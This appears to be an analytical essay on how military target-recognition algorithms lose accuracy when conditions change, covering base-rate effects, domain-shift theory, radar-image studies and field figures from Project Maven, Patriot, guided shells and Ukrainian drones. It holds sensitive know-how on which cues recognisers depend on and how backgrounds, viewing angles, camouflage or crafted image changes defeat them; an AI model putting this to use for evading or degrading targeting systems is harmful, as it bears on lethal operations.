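In the village example, the base rate changes because the training labels come from places full of guerrillas, while the algorithm runs in a village with very few. In a pure case of this shift, suspicious objects are much rarer, but both suspicious and innocent objects look as they did in training. The classifier can still tell them apart as well as before, yet most of its alerts can be wrong.

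When both sides drive Russian tanks, the meaning of the input changes. A photograph of a tank looks the same as it did in the last war, but the tank is now sometimes not a target. If 40 of the 100 tanks in an area belong to friendly forces, a classifier that recognises every tank perfectly has a positive predictive value of 60 percent for targets. Data on heat and metal content may help with leaves and camouflage, but they cannot distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones, because both are equally hot and contain the same metals. The algorithm would need a different kind of input, such as position reports from friendly units.

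The fourth case is a missile that always swerves right in peacetime but swerves left once war starts. Suppose US sensors recorded 1,000 peacetime flights without a single swerve to the left. Using the rule of three, the defenders would estimate the rate of left swerves at below 0.3 percent, but that estimate would be useless for predicting wartime flights because the enemy chose which flights to show. Observing more peacetime flights would only make the defenders more confident in the wrong prediction.

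An enemy can also interfere with the input directly. Kuntz cites a study in which researchers altered a photograph of an academic building so that an image-recognition algorithm identified it as a dinosaur. People could not see the change. She expects such attacks to work better the more the enemy knows about how the algorithm reaches its answers.

Most real operations will mix these kinds of shift. For example, spring leaves change the inputs, but they also change what a photograph showing only trees means. Such a photograph almost certainly had no camp in it in winter, but in spring the leaves may hide one. The distinctions are still useful, because staff who know which kind of shift they face also know which of their old figures they can keep.

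### The same algorithm with fewer targets

If only the base rate changes, staff can still use the old sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Sensitivity is the share of real targets the algorithm detects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other objects it wrongly flags, so neither depends on how many targets there are. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged objects that are real targets, changes with the base rate. The table shows how one invented algorithm classifies 1,000 objects in three settings.

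| | Half military | 2 percent military | 2 percent military, weaker performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Targets detected | 450 | 18 | 12 |
| False alarms | 25 | 49 | 98 |
| Overall accuracy | 92.5% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 95% | 27% | 11% |

In the first setting, 450 of the algorithm's 475 alerts are real targets. In the second, only 18 of its 67 alerts are real, although it still classifies 90 percent of targets and 95 percent of non-targets correctly. Overall accuracy rises from 92.5 to 94.9 percent because almost all the objects are now non-targets, which the algorithm classifies more accurately. An official who compared the two accuracy figures would conclude that the algorithm had improved, even though nearly three in four of its alerts are now false.

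Odds show why the fall is so steep. An alert multiplies the odds that an object is a target by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 90/5, or 18. When half the objects are targets, the odds are 1 to 1 before the alert and 18 to 1 after it, a probability of about 95 percent. When 2 percent are targets, the odds rise from 1 to 49 to 18 to 49, a probability of about 27 percent. To get back to 95 percent with the same sensitivity, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent. By the rule of three, testers could support that lower rate only by running the algorithm on almost 3,000 non-targets without a false alarm.

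In the third setting, the inputs also change. The few remaining targets are harder to recognise, and the civilian objects look more like targets than before. An alert now multiplies the odds that an object is a target by only 6, and 12 of the 110 alerts are real.

Moving the algorithm in the other direction, from the 2 percent setting to one where half the objects are military, raises positive predictive value to 95 percent but also raises missed targets from 2 to 50. Soldiers who treat every object without an alert as harmless would be wrong about 50 objects in 525, or nearly one in ten, compared with 2 in 933 before the move.

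Staff who have only a rough idea of the new base rate can calculate a range for positive predictive value. If they estimate from intelligence that 2 to 10 percent of the vehicles in a district are military, the range is 27 to 67 percent, provided that sensitivity and the false-alarm rate have not changed.

The staff might also try to work out the base rate from the number of alerts. With a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, only a base rate of 2 percent produces 67 alerts per 1,000 objects. But suppose the staff are in the third setting without knowing it. They see 110 alerts, assume the old rates and conclude that about 7 percent of the objects are military and that 58 percent of the alerts are real, when only 11 percent of the alerts are. They cannot tell from the count alone whether enemy vehicles or mistakes have increased, so someone would have to check what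 some of the objects were.

### A ceiling on the error in a new setting

Computer scientists have tried to work out how much worse a classifier can get when it moves. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result for classifiers that choose between two labels. Leaving aside a term for the limited number of sample images, it is:

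new error ≤ old error + ½ × distance + λ

The old error is the classifier's error rate in the setting where the developers trained it. The distance measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings, without regard to the right answers. Lambda (λ) is the smallest total that the old and new error rates can add up to for a single classifier used in both settings.

The proof compares the classifier in use, A, with the best single classifier, B. Whenever A is wrong on a new image, either B is wrong too or the two disagree. A's error rate on the new images is therefore at most B's error rate there plus the share of new images on which they disagree. The distance is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers of the given type, between how often a pair disagrees on old images and how often it disagrees on new ones. The share of new images on which A and B disagree can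 therefore exceed the share of old ones by at most half the distance. On the old images, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that share is at most the sum of their old error rates. A's error rate on the new images is thus at most its old error rate, plus half the distance, plus B's error rates on the old and new images.

To estimate a distance of this kind, analysts need images from the new setting but no labels for them. They mark each old image 0 and each new image 1, and train a second program to tell the two sets apart. The distance ranges from near 0, if the program can only guess, to a maximum of 2, if it never makes a mistake. Suppose the best such program misclassifies 40 percent of the images in each set. The distance is then 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.4), or 0.4. With an old error of 5 percent and a λ of 4 percent, the new error is at most 5 + 20 + 4, or 29 percent. This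 is only an upper limit, so the actual error might be much lower, such as 6 percent.

The ceiling is often too high to be useful. A program could easily separate winter photographs of a deciduous forest from spring ones by the leaves. The distance might then be close to 2, half of it close to 1, and the ceiling above 100 percent. A camp-finding algorithm that ignored trees might still work well, but the formula would not show it. In practice the estimate can also be too low, because the best separating program is usually too hard to compute, and analysts who settle for a weaker one will underestimate the distance.

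Before a war, a commander's staff can use tests to estimate the algorithm's error under the old conditions. They can only partly estimate how much the new battlefield differs from those conditions. Satellites and reconnaissance flights can photograph the terrain, buildings and civilian traffic in the right season, but not the camouflage and decoys that the enemy is holding back until the first day of fighting.

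Nobody can measure λ beforehand, because that requires right answers from the new setting. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some classifier does well in both settings, which is reasonable for their problems. One of their examples is a spam filter that moves from one person's email to another's, and people largely agree on what spam is. They also prove a simpler bound with a separate term for changes in the right answers, which they expect to be small in practice. Tian's lecture slides on a related bound (*Lecture 2*, 2024) call a change in the inputs "covariate shift" and a change in the right answers "posterior drift".

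On a battlefield where both sides use Russian tanks, the whole problem is that the correct answers have changed. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 images show a tank, and every tank in the last war was hostile, but 40 of every 100 are now friendly. The images look the same as before, so the distance is zero, and a perfect tank detector has an old error of zero. The best single classifier must call either all the tanks targets or none of them, because it can't tell friendly tanks from hostile ones. Its smallest combined error is 4 percent, so the formula's upper limit on the new error is also 4 percent. That limit is correct for overall error, but 40 percent of the alerts point at friendly crews. Even with a reliable value for every term in the formula, a commander would still need the base rate and separate rates for false alarms and missed targets.

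More recent experiments also show that similar inputs are not enough. One family of training methods tries to reduce the distance by making old and new inputs look alike to the classifier. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested established methods on three image benchmarks with misleading correlations and very little unlabelled data from the new setting. Most did poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper's own method, which does not rely on reducing the distance, raised accuracy in the new setting over ordinary training by a reported 38.9 percent on one benchmark and 6.6 percent on another, so the size of the gain evidently depends a lot on the shift.

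Other researchers try to do without labels by predicting where a classifier will fail. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025), which the US Army partly funded, uses such predictions to rank performance across settings. The ranking is only as good as the predictions, which may miss important failures when one class is much rarer than the other, as in the district where 2 percent of the objects are military. The experiments also covered only two datasets, so they are a weak basis for a targeting decision.

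### Where old and new accuracy rise together

The formula allows accuracy in a new setting to vary widely, but in practice it often rises with accuracy in the familiar one. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to modern neural networks, and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar data. In most of the comparisons they report, the models that did better on the familiar data also did better on the unfamiliar data, and the results lay close to a line.

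Their experiment with satellite images is the closest to military use. The models learned from images taken between 2002 and 2013, and the researchers tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, scoring each model by its accuracy in the region of the world where it was least accurate. Across 162 models, a straight line relating old scores to new ones explained 98.4 percent of the variation in the new scores, after the researchers stretched the accuracy scale near its ends. The pattern also held for photographs with added fog, and more loosely for animal photographs from cameras in new places.

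This is evidence that a test score has some value in a new setting. Where the pattern holds, a procurement officer choosing between two classifiers can buy the one with the higher test score. Miller and colleagues also found that the pattern often held for a range of similar shifts, so someone who has seen it in one new region has some reason to expect it in the next.

A classifier may not be as accurate on a new battlefield as it was before. In nearly all of the comparisons, the new scores were lower than the old ones, and the size of the drop differed between settings. The drop can be explained with a mathematical model in which each of two classes is a cloud of points, and the shift moves the centres of the clouds closer together or makes the clouds wider. If accuracy is converted into standard deviations, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and about 84 percent becomes 1, the new value is roughly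 the old value multiplied by a constant. The constant is the factor by which the distance between the centres changes, divided by the factor by which the width changes.

If the centres move to 70 percent of their old distance and the width stays the same, classifiers that scored 95 and 90 percent will score about 87.5 and 81.5 percent. If the clouds also become 40 percent wider, the scores will be about 79.5 and 74 percent. The better classifier stays better in both cases, so staff can choose between the two without knowing the constant, but they need it to judge whether either will score at least 85 percent. To find it, they need results from the new setting with the correct answers attached, which they don't have before a war.

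Miller and colleagues also found shifts where the pattern did not hold. In one experiment, models trained to find tumours in tissue images from some hospitals were tested on images from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models that were all 95 percent accurate on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance level, to 95 percent on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. A drone force that changes its camera supplier could plausibly face the same problem, although a new camera may not always be as disruptive as a new hospital.

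Image noise was another exception. The line explained only 44 percent of the variation when the researchers added random noise of the same strength in every direction, but 93 percent when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. Two kinds of noise can therefore both look grainy to an operator but differ greatly in how predictable their effects are.

An intelligent opponent can also break the pattern. In the mathematical model, the line depends on the direction of the shift being unrelated to the classifiers tested. If someone who knows the classifiers picks the direction, two classifiers with equal test scores can differ widely in accuracy after the shift. An enemy who has captured a drone and studied its software could do that.

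### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Later studies question how reassuring the orderly pattern is. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies coherent groups of examples within the new settings' test sets for which a higher score in the old setting predicted a lower score in the new one. In some cases, such a group made up more than half of the new data.

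An invented example shows how this is possible. A new test set has 600 photographs of vehicles on roads and 400 of vehicles under trees. Classifier A, which scored higher in the old setting, gets 570 of the road photographs and 200 of the forest photographs right, or 77 percent overall. Classifier B gets 510 and 240 right, or 75 percent overall. A still has the higher overall score, as is usual, but B is the better choice for a commander who is about to fight in the forest. The study used a method designed to search for groups where the ranking reverses, so its result shows that such reversals exist and can be large, but not how often a new battlefield would produce one.

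Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, question the benchmarks themselves. They worked out when a shift shows whether a model depends on spurious features, and found that old and new accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation in those cases. Most of the leading benchmarks show the two rising together, so they conclude that these benchmarks mostly leave out the shifts that would do harm. If they are right, the earlier results were good partly because the tests were too easy. That would matter a great deal in war, where the enemy looks for the cues an algorithm depends on.

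The relation between old and new scores may reverse even without a clever enemy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant details in the inputs can be enough to make models with better old scores do worse on new data. Military training data could well have both problems, since analysts often label blurred images of objects that nobody on the ground has checked.

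Training a model to cope with changed conditions can lower its accuracy on familiar data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization, which favors cues that predict equally well in several training environments. The study built misleading shortcuts into texts and then reversed them in the test, much as Kuntz's missile reverses its swerve. In all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, ordinary training did better on familiar data, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, but invariant risk minimization did better after the reversal, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Because the experiment used text and an artificial reversal, the size of the gap is a poor guide to results on images of vehicles.

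Similar reversals appear in models trained for one narrow task. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared a specialised model with its baseline on questions increasingly far from the specialised model's training data. The specialised model's lead shrank with distance, and on the most distant questions it did worse than the baseline.

A high average score is also not a sign that results will be stable. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) examined how much models' results varied across different versions of a dataset. In forecasting tasks, models with smaller errors also tended to vary less. In image classification, which is closer to target recognition, the study found no statistically significant relation between performance and variation. Because the study used versions of one dataset rather than new settings, it tested stability only under fairly mild changes.

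The earlier finding still stands for many ordinary shifts, such as a few years' difference between satellite images, but together these studies weaken the case for extending it to forests full of hidden vehicles or to an enemy who has studied the algorithm.

### Assumptions that would justify an inference

A commander can still infer something from past results if staff can state the assumption that connects the old setting to the new one and give reasons for it.

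The easiest case is a new mix of familiar conditions. Suppose a classifier is 95 percent accurate in open country and 80 percent accurate in towns. A test with 90 percent open country gives an overall score of 93.5 percent. If 70 percent of the next operation will take place in towns, staff can expect 84.5 percent, provided that the towns resemble those in the test and the test has enough images of both settings. Brown and colleagues recommend measuring performance on separate parts of the test set because testers may not know how common each condition will be.

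If only the base rate changes, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate carry over, and staff can recalculate positive predictive value. This holds only if both real targets and civilian objects look as they did in the test. It fails if soldiers paint their trucks white or if farmers start to drive surplus army vehicles.

When the inputs are new, staff have to argue that the cues the algorithm relies on will still be present and will still mean the same thing. Physics can sometimes support this argument. A tank's engine produces heat in every country, so there is better reason to expect a classifier that relies on heat to work in a new forest than one that relies on the vehicle's outline against snow. The developers would have to show which cue the classifier uses, and staff would have to check that friendly forces do not produce the same cue.

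Success in several unlike places is better evidence about how an algorithm will do in the next place than a large number of images from one, but it is still limited evidence. Suppose each place counts as a single trial and the next war is a random draw from the same family of places. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, five successful moves would then put the chance of failure in the sixth only below about 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Twenty would put it below about 14 percent, but few armies will ever have 20 wars to learn from. The theoretical literature has a similar weakness. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) argues that most guarantees for unseen settings depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as knowledge of the target setting or access to enough diverse settings, sometimes infinitely many. It also notes that methods designed to generalise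 often fail to do consistently better than ordinary training.

Staff also have to judge what the enemy can change and how difficult each change would be. Reversing a missile's swerve may take only a software change, but hiding the heat of a thousand tanks takes a lot of equipment. An estimate that depends on engine heat may therefore stay valid longer than one that depends on the direction of the missile's swerve. Test results can show which cue an algorithm uses, but intelligence officers have to judge whether the enemy knows about the cue and has the means to remove it.

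## What has been measured when conditions changed

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, hid the vehicles in radar images of ten military vehicles to find out which cue an algorithm uses to identify them. A modern neural network trained on the full images named the right vehicle 99.1 percent of the time. The same kind of network, trained and tested on images with the middle blacked out so that only a thin frame of ground remained, scored 73.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

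In experiments like this, researchers know the right answers and can change one condition at a time. Generals and journalists have also given accuracy figures for real military systems. Those figures are closer to what a commander wants to know, but they rarely come with a number of trials or a definition of success, so they can't be averaged with laboratory results.

### Radar images of vehicles

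Shaya's images come from MSTAR, a set of synthetic aperture radar images. The US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, released it in the late 1990s. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes it receives along an aircraft's flight path into one detailed picture, and it works at night and through cloud. In MSTAR's standard test, developers train an algorithm on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. That change is very small, and networks now get about 99 percent of the test images right.

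Algorithms have also scored well in many harder tests on MSTAR, but accuracy falls when the angle changes by a large amount. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of published methods, gives an average accuracy of 98.15 percent when the angle changes from 17 to 30 degrees, but 76.32 percent at 45 degrees. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), a standard network scored 96.4 percent at 30 degrees and the paper's own method 98.4 percent. The angle tests are easy in one respect, because the algorithm only has to choose among three or four kinds of vehicle. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports 98.36 percent for vehicles in configurations that differed from the training examples.

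The ground around the vehicles is a bigger reason for doubt. Radar researchers warned in 2004 and 2005 that several methods scored well on MSTAR because the training and test images shared the same ground. Shaya's experiment shows that the ground contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but a network may not use that information when the vehicle is also in the image. In an earlier, more direct experiment that Shaya recounts, Belloni and colleagues trained a classifier on full images and removed the ground only in the test. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent. Part of that fall may have occurred because the classifier was not trained on images with blacked-out ground. But when another group replaced the ground in the test images with different ground, accuracy still fell to between 50 and 60 percent.

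*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a newer set of radar images, of the same name, that deliberately varies the conditions. A drone carried radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland and two kinds of open ground. The researchers trained ten models and changed one condition at a time between training and test. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that the best model in each test identified correctly, and the percentage for SARATR-X, a large model first trained on about 180,000 other radar images. Guessing would score 2.5 percent.

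| What changed | Best of ten models | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Downward angle, from 15 degrees to between 30 and 60 | 43.1 | 39.9 |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6 | 19.5 |
| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | 29.0 | 26.4 |

Most of the accuracy remained after the first two changes, which concern the radar itself. An air force might therefore lose little accuracy by switching its radar to another frequency band, but it could lose most of its accuracy by moving the radar from open ground into a city.

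Large recent models are more robust, but only to some of these changes. After the change of frequency band, SARATR-X scored 89.2 percent and VGG16, a network design from 2014, scored 78.8 percent. In the new scenes, VGG16 scored slightly higher than SARATR-X, at 21.6 percent against 19.5. The best model there was HDANet, which had scored only 89.1 percent under familiar conditions. An official who chose by the score under familiar conditions would have bought SARATR-X, which was less accurate than HDANet in the city. Miller and colleagues found that models with higher scores under familiar conditions usually also score higher under new ones, but these results are an exception.

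The fall from 96 percent to about 30 is probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers split the familiar images at random into training and test sets, and Shaya notes that images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so the 96 percent is likely too high. The models also had to tell apart 40 types, including 13 kinds of car. Confusing two kinds of car counted as an error, but it would not put either on a target list. A model that only had to separate tanks from buses might lose much less accuracy.

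Shaya repeated the scene test with parts of each image hidden. In the new scenes, the network scored 22.8 percent on full images and 30.8 percent on images showing only a square around the vehicle, so the background had caused some of its errors. Yet hiding the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points that the network had lost. The vehicles' own images had changed as well, because buildings and trees can block the radar or add echoes. The square is also 80 pixels wide, while a typical vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels wide, so about two thirds of Shaya's "target-only" image is still ground or shadow.

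In Shaya's version of the test, SARATR-X scored 16.8 percent on the full images. On both MSTAR and *ATRNet-STAR*, it relied on the background more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that a model learns a great deal about terrain from training on so many radar images. Neither network did well in new scenes in either study, and the two studies differ on which did better, so the order may depend on details of the training.

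Viewing angle is easier to plan for than scenery, since a crew usually knows it before take-off. Shaya trained networks on 14 combinations of four downward angles, always with 230 images per vehicle type, and tested them at the angles left out. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. The number of training angles made almost no difference. For a test at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0 percent, while dividing the same number of images between 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9 percent. The extra angles might have helped if there had been many more images at every angle. A commander who hears that an algorithm has learned from many conditions should ask how close the nearest one is to the planned operation.

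Armies often have many images of their own and civilian vehicles but few of the enemy's. Shaya created a similar imbalance by training a network on images from the test angle for 30 vehicle types but not for the other ten. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those ten was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had images from the test angle. The network misclassified 89.5 percent of the images of those ten types as one of the other 30. It had apparently learned to classify any vehicle viewed from that angle as one of the 30.

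Accuracy on the 30 types was 68.6 percent. Staff arriving in a new theatre may be able to photograph only friendly vehicles. If they check an algorithm on those, they may get a similarly encouraging figure that is almost useless for judging its accuracy on the enemy's vehicles.

### The Air Force's missile recogniser

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said an experimental target recogniser had performed poorly on data from a new sensor. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the first sensor looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, while the new one looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence in its answers was 90 percent.

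The program was therefore very poorly calibrated in the new conditions. Kuntz wants commanders to be able to raise the threshold when civilians are near, but doing so would help very little, because many of the wrong identifications would still pass it.

Simpson's remark is weaker evidence than people who repeat the figure tend to assume. According to Defense One, he said the program had done well under the original conditions, but he gave no score for them and did not say how many images were used. The figure could mean that the program found a quarter of the missiles or that a quarter of its alerts were right. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which change lowered the program's accuracy. The angle alone could plausibly have done so, since Shaya's network scored 22.4 percent when trained at 15 degrees and tested at 60, though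 its task was different and its type of sensor may have been too.

Simpson blamed the training data and did not think that the Air Force should give up on such programs. The obvious remedy is to collect more varied data, but that is harder for an air force than for a driverless-car company, because anyone can film pedestrians from many angles but Chinese and Russian missiles are seldom seen. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images, which may differ from real ones in ways that affect the algorithm's performance.

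### Project Maven from Somalia to Ukraine

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, has worked in more theatres than any other American recognition program with published figures. Its earliest figures seem to contradict each other. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports about 80 percent accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building one week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. Special operators there disconnected the software at first because they found it useless.

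Both figures could be correct if the 80 percent is sensitivity, because an algorithm that finds most of the real objects can still produce more false alarms than correct detections. The magazine does not say which measure it used.

Jack Shanahan, the general in charge of the project, said in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) that the software still worked in its new location, but that the area had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that were not in the training videos. His team therefore needed to refine the algorithm during the first five days. An accuracy figure from after the adjustment would not reflect the five days of work that the move required.

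Algorithms did worse after other moves. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that models had a success rate of 70 percent in Afghanistan but only 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The drop fits Shaya's findings about backgrounds, though the review doesn't define success or give the number of people or images the figures cover. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

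The best-known comparison with people also comes from Ukraine. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven was right closer to 60 percent of the time and less than 30 percent in snow. The figures do not include the soldiers' accuracy in snow, so the gap in those conditions is unknown. They also do not measure speed. Manson describes a video in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking towards the site of a planned drone strike. Maven took less than a second when run on the same video. One video is not enough to establish average speeds, but it shows why an armed force might want a less accurate program working beside its analysts.

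Maven could also improve quickly. According to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks in the first weeks of the Russian invasion. The Americans gathered more satellite images, asked their suppliers for better algorithms and retrained them overnight on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find tanks. By May the 18th Airborne Corps was often passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, with a record of 267 in one day, according to Kraus.

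This is the strongest evidence in Maven's history for the Pentagon's plan to field algorithms early and correct them in use, but the conditions were unusually favorable. A stationary column many miles long provided plenty of training images, and analysts could identify it as Russian with little help from an algorithm. The United States also had time to experiment because it was not under attack.

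Maven still made errors after the retraining. *Point, click, destroy* reports that, long after the system arrived in Ukraine, it produced ten wrong detections for every square kilometre it examined. That would be 1,000 false alarms over 100 square kilometres. Whether analysts could tolerate that many depends on how many real targets the same area contained, which the review does not give.

The team also cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. This selection probably raised accuracy, but it also makes the chosen algorithms' earlier scores too favourable as a forecast, just as validation scores are too favourable when they have been used to choose a model.

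More recent public figures mostly measure speed and volume. Manson said in March 2026 that US forces had struck 7,800 targets in the war with Iran, with Maven playing a part. That figure doesn't show how many of the software's identifications were wrong, or how many of those errors people caught.

### AI tools that propose plans

The Air Force's 2025 planning experiments tested a different skill. In DASH-2, held near Las Vegas that summer, AI tools and human crews had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in speed at 400-fold. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives a slower figure of ten seconds for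 one plan, which may describe a different tool or be a looser version of the same remark.

Claude added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for use in cloudy weather, though it might have been an excellent choice on a clear day. Such mistakes resemble the failures of image recognisers in new conditions, because a plan that is right in one setting becomes wrong when a condition the developers left out of the tool changes.

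Claude gave no error rate, so the experiment cannot show whether the tools saved time overall. If an officer needed two minutes to check each of the ten plans, checking them all would take 20 minutes, longer than the crews took to write three plans of their own. An officer who could stop at the first good plan would finish much sooner. The teams had only two weeks to build their tools, and Claude said a system for real use would take longer.

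The Air Force has reported better results for the other two experiments. It claimed that in DASH-1, earlier in 2025, AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made. After DASH-3 it announced that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of people's plans. This differs strikingly from Claude's account of DASH-2, but it compares people in general with the best of several tools, chosen after the contest, which favours the tools. All three experiments took place at the Air Force's own test centre, so they are weak evidence of how the tools would plan against an enemy whose methods their developers had not seen.

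### Patriot and guided shells

Weapons without machine learning have had similar trouble in new wars, and some of their failures are better documented. The US Army developed the Patriot air defence system mainly to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, and expected crews to move it every few hours. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews in Saudi Arabia left it running in one place for days to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles. Patriot's software had a tiny timing error that grew the longer the system ran. After about 100 hours the error was a third of a second, enough to make the radar look for a Scud more than half a kilometre from its real position. On February 25 a Scud struck a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers.

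The General Accounting Office, which audited government programs for Congress, found in 1992 that Israeli data had revealed the problem two weeks before the strike. The Army had already written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the strike. Retraining Maven took only one night, but the people who did it had good communications and were not under missile attack.

The same war showed how hard it is to measure accuracy in combat. The Army eventually estimated that Patriot had succeeded against more than 70 percent of the Scuds it engaged in Saudi Arabia and more than 40 percent in Israel. The auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. That figure is not a success rate, because some of the other engagements may have been successes that nobody could prove.

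By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army had improved Patriot, and it did much better against missiles. But Patriot units also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Tornado's flight matched Patriot's broad criteria for a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft's friendly identification signal was not working. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had to engage only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so few real targets, even a very low false-alarm rate is dangerous. If Patriot had misidentified one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles.

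Accuracy fell faster when Russia jammed guided shells in Ukraine. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that about 70 percent of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 percent did after several weeks of Russian adaptation. The *Washington Post*, which saw Ukrainian assessments, also reported that the hit rate fell below 10 percent before Ukraine stopped using the shells.

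Neither the shell nor the terrain had changed. An officer who averaged all the results would also have been misled. If Ukraine had fired 100 shells at the early rate and 100 at the later one, the average would have been 38 percent, far too low for the first period and far too high for the next shell. Because the enemy was adapting, the most recent results were much more useful than the larger record.

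### Drones that finish the attack themselves

The software that Ukrainian makers added to their drones to cope with jamming is often called terminal guidance, because it steers a drone through the last part of its flight after the operator has chosen a target. According to a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, 10 to 20 percent of drones hit their targets under manual control, compared with 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation in the final approach.

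That is a very large gain in difficult conditions, and it is probably the best public evidence that image software can work in combat. But it is mainly evidence about following a target. The operator has usually already identified the object as a Russian truck, and the software only has to keep it in view for the last part of the flight. Most of the gain may come from drones no longer crashing when the radio link fails. A commander who wanted a drone to find trucks by itself on a road with buses would learn little from the 70 to 80 percent figure, because it does not include the mistakes the drone would make in choosing targets.

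Camouflage causes trouble at that earlier stage. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective for "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". He gave no hit rates for camouflaged vehicles, and he has an interest in describing where his products work. Still, his remark suggests that drones that do well against an army advancing in the open may do worse once that army stops and hides. The article adds that his description might fit Iran's fixed military sites. Even fixed sites can change. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school in Minab that a US missile struck on the first day of the war once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound.

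American developers have had less success with recognition on the drone itself. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not worked well on the new US drones she investigated. Developers had adapted Maven algorithms, previously used to find objects such as tanks in satellite images, to recognise ships from a drone. They used large amounts of data on Chinese vessels and could show that the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. The effort fell short partly because the software was late and hard to fit into many types of drone, so the change from satellite to drone images was not the only cause.

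Her sources still thought such drones might be useful at sea in a war over Taiwan. If civilian ships had time to leave an area, friendly vessels stayed out, and everything that remained was hostile, the drone would only need to detect a ship, not identify it. The commander would have chosen an easier task for the software, which would be no better at recognising ships.

### Which results become public

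Outsiders see only part of the record. Maven's budget is secret, and Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from journalists' freedom-of-information requests for years. Manson told The Wire China that there were no public examples of how an algorithm had performed in war when she began her research. Most of what people now know comes from officials who chose to speak, and Kraus wonders whether they sometimes gave her a curated version.

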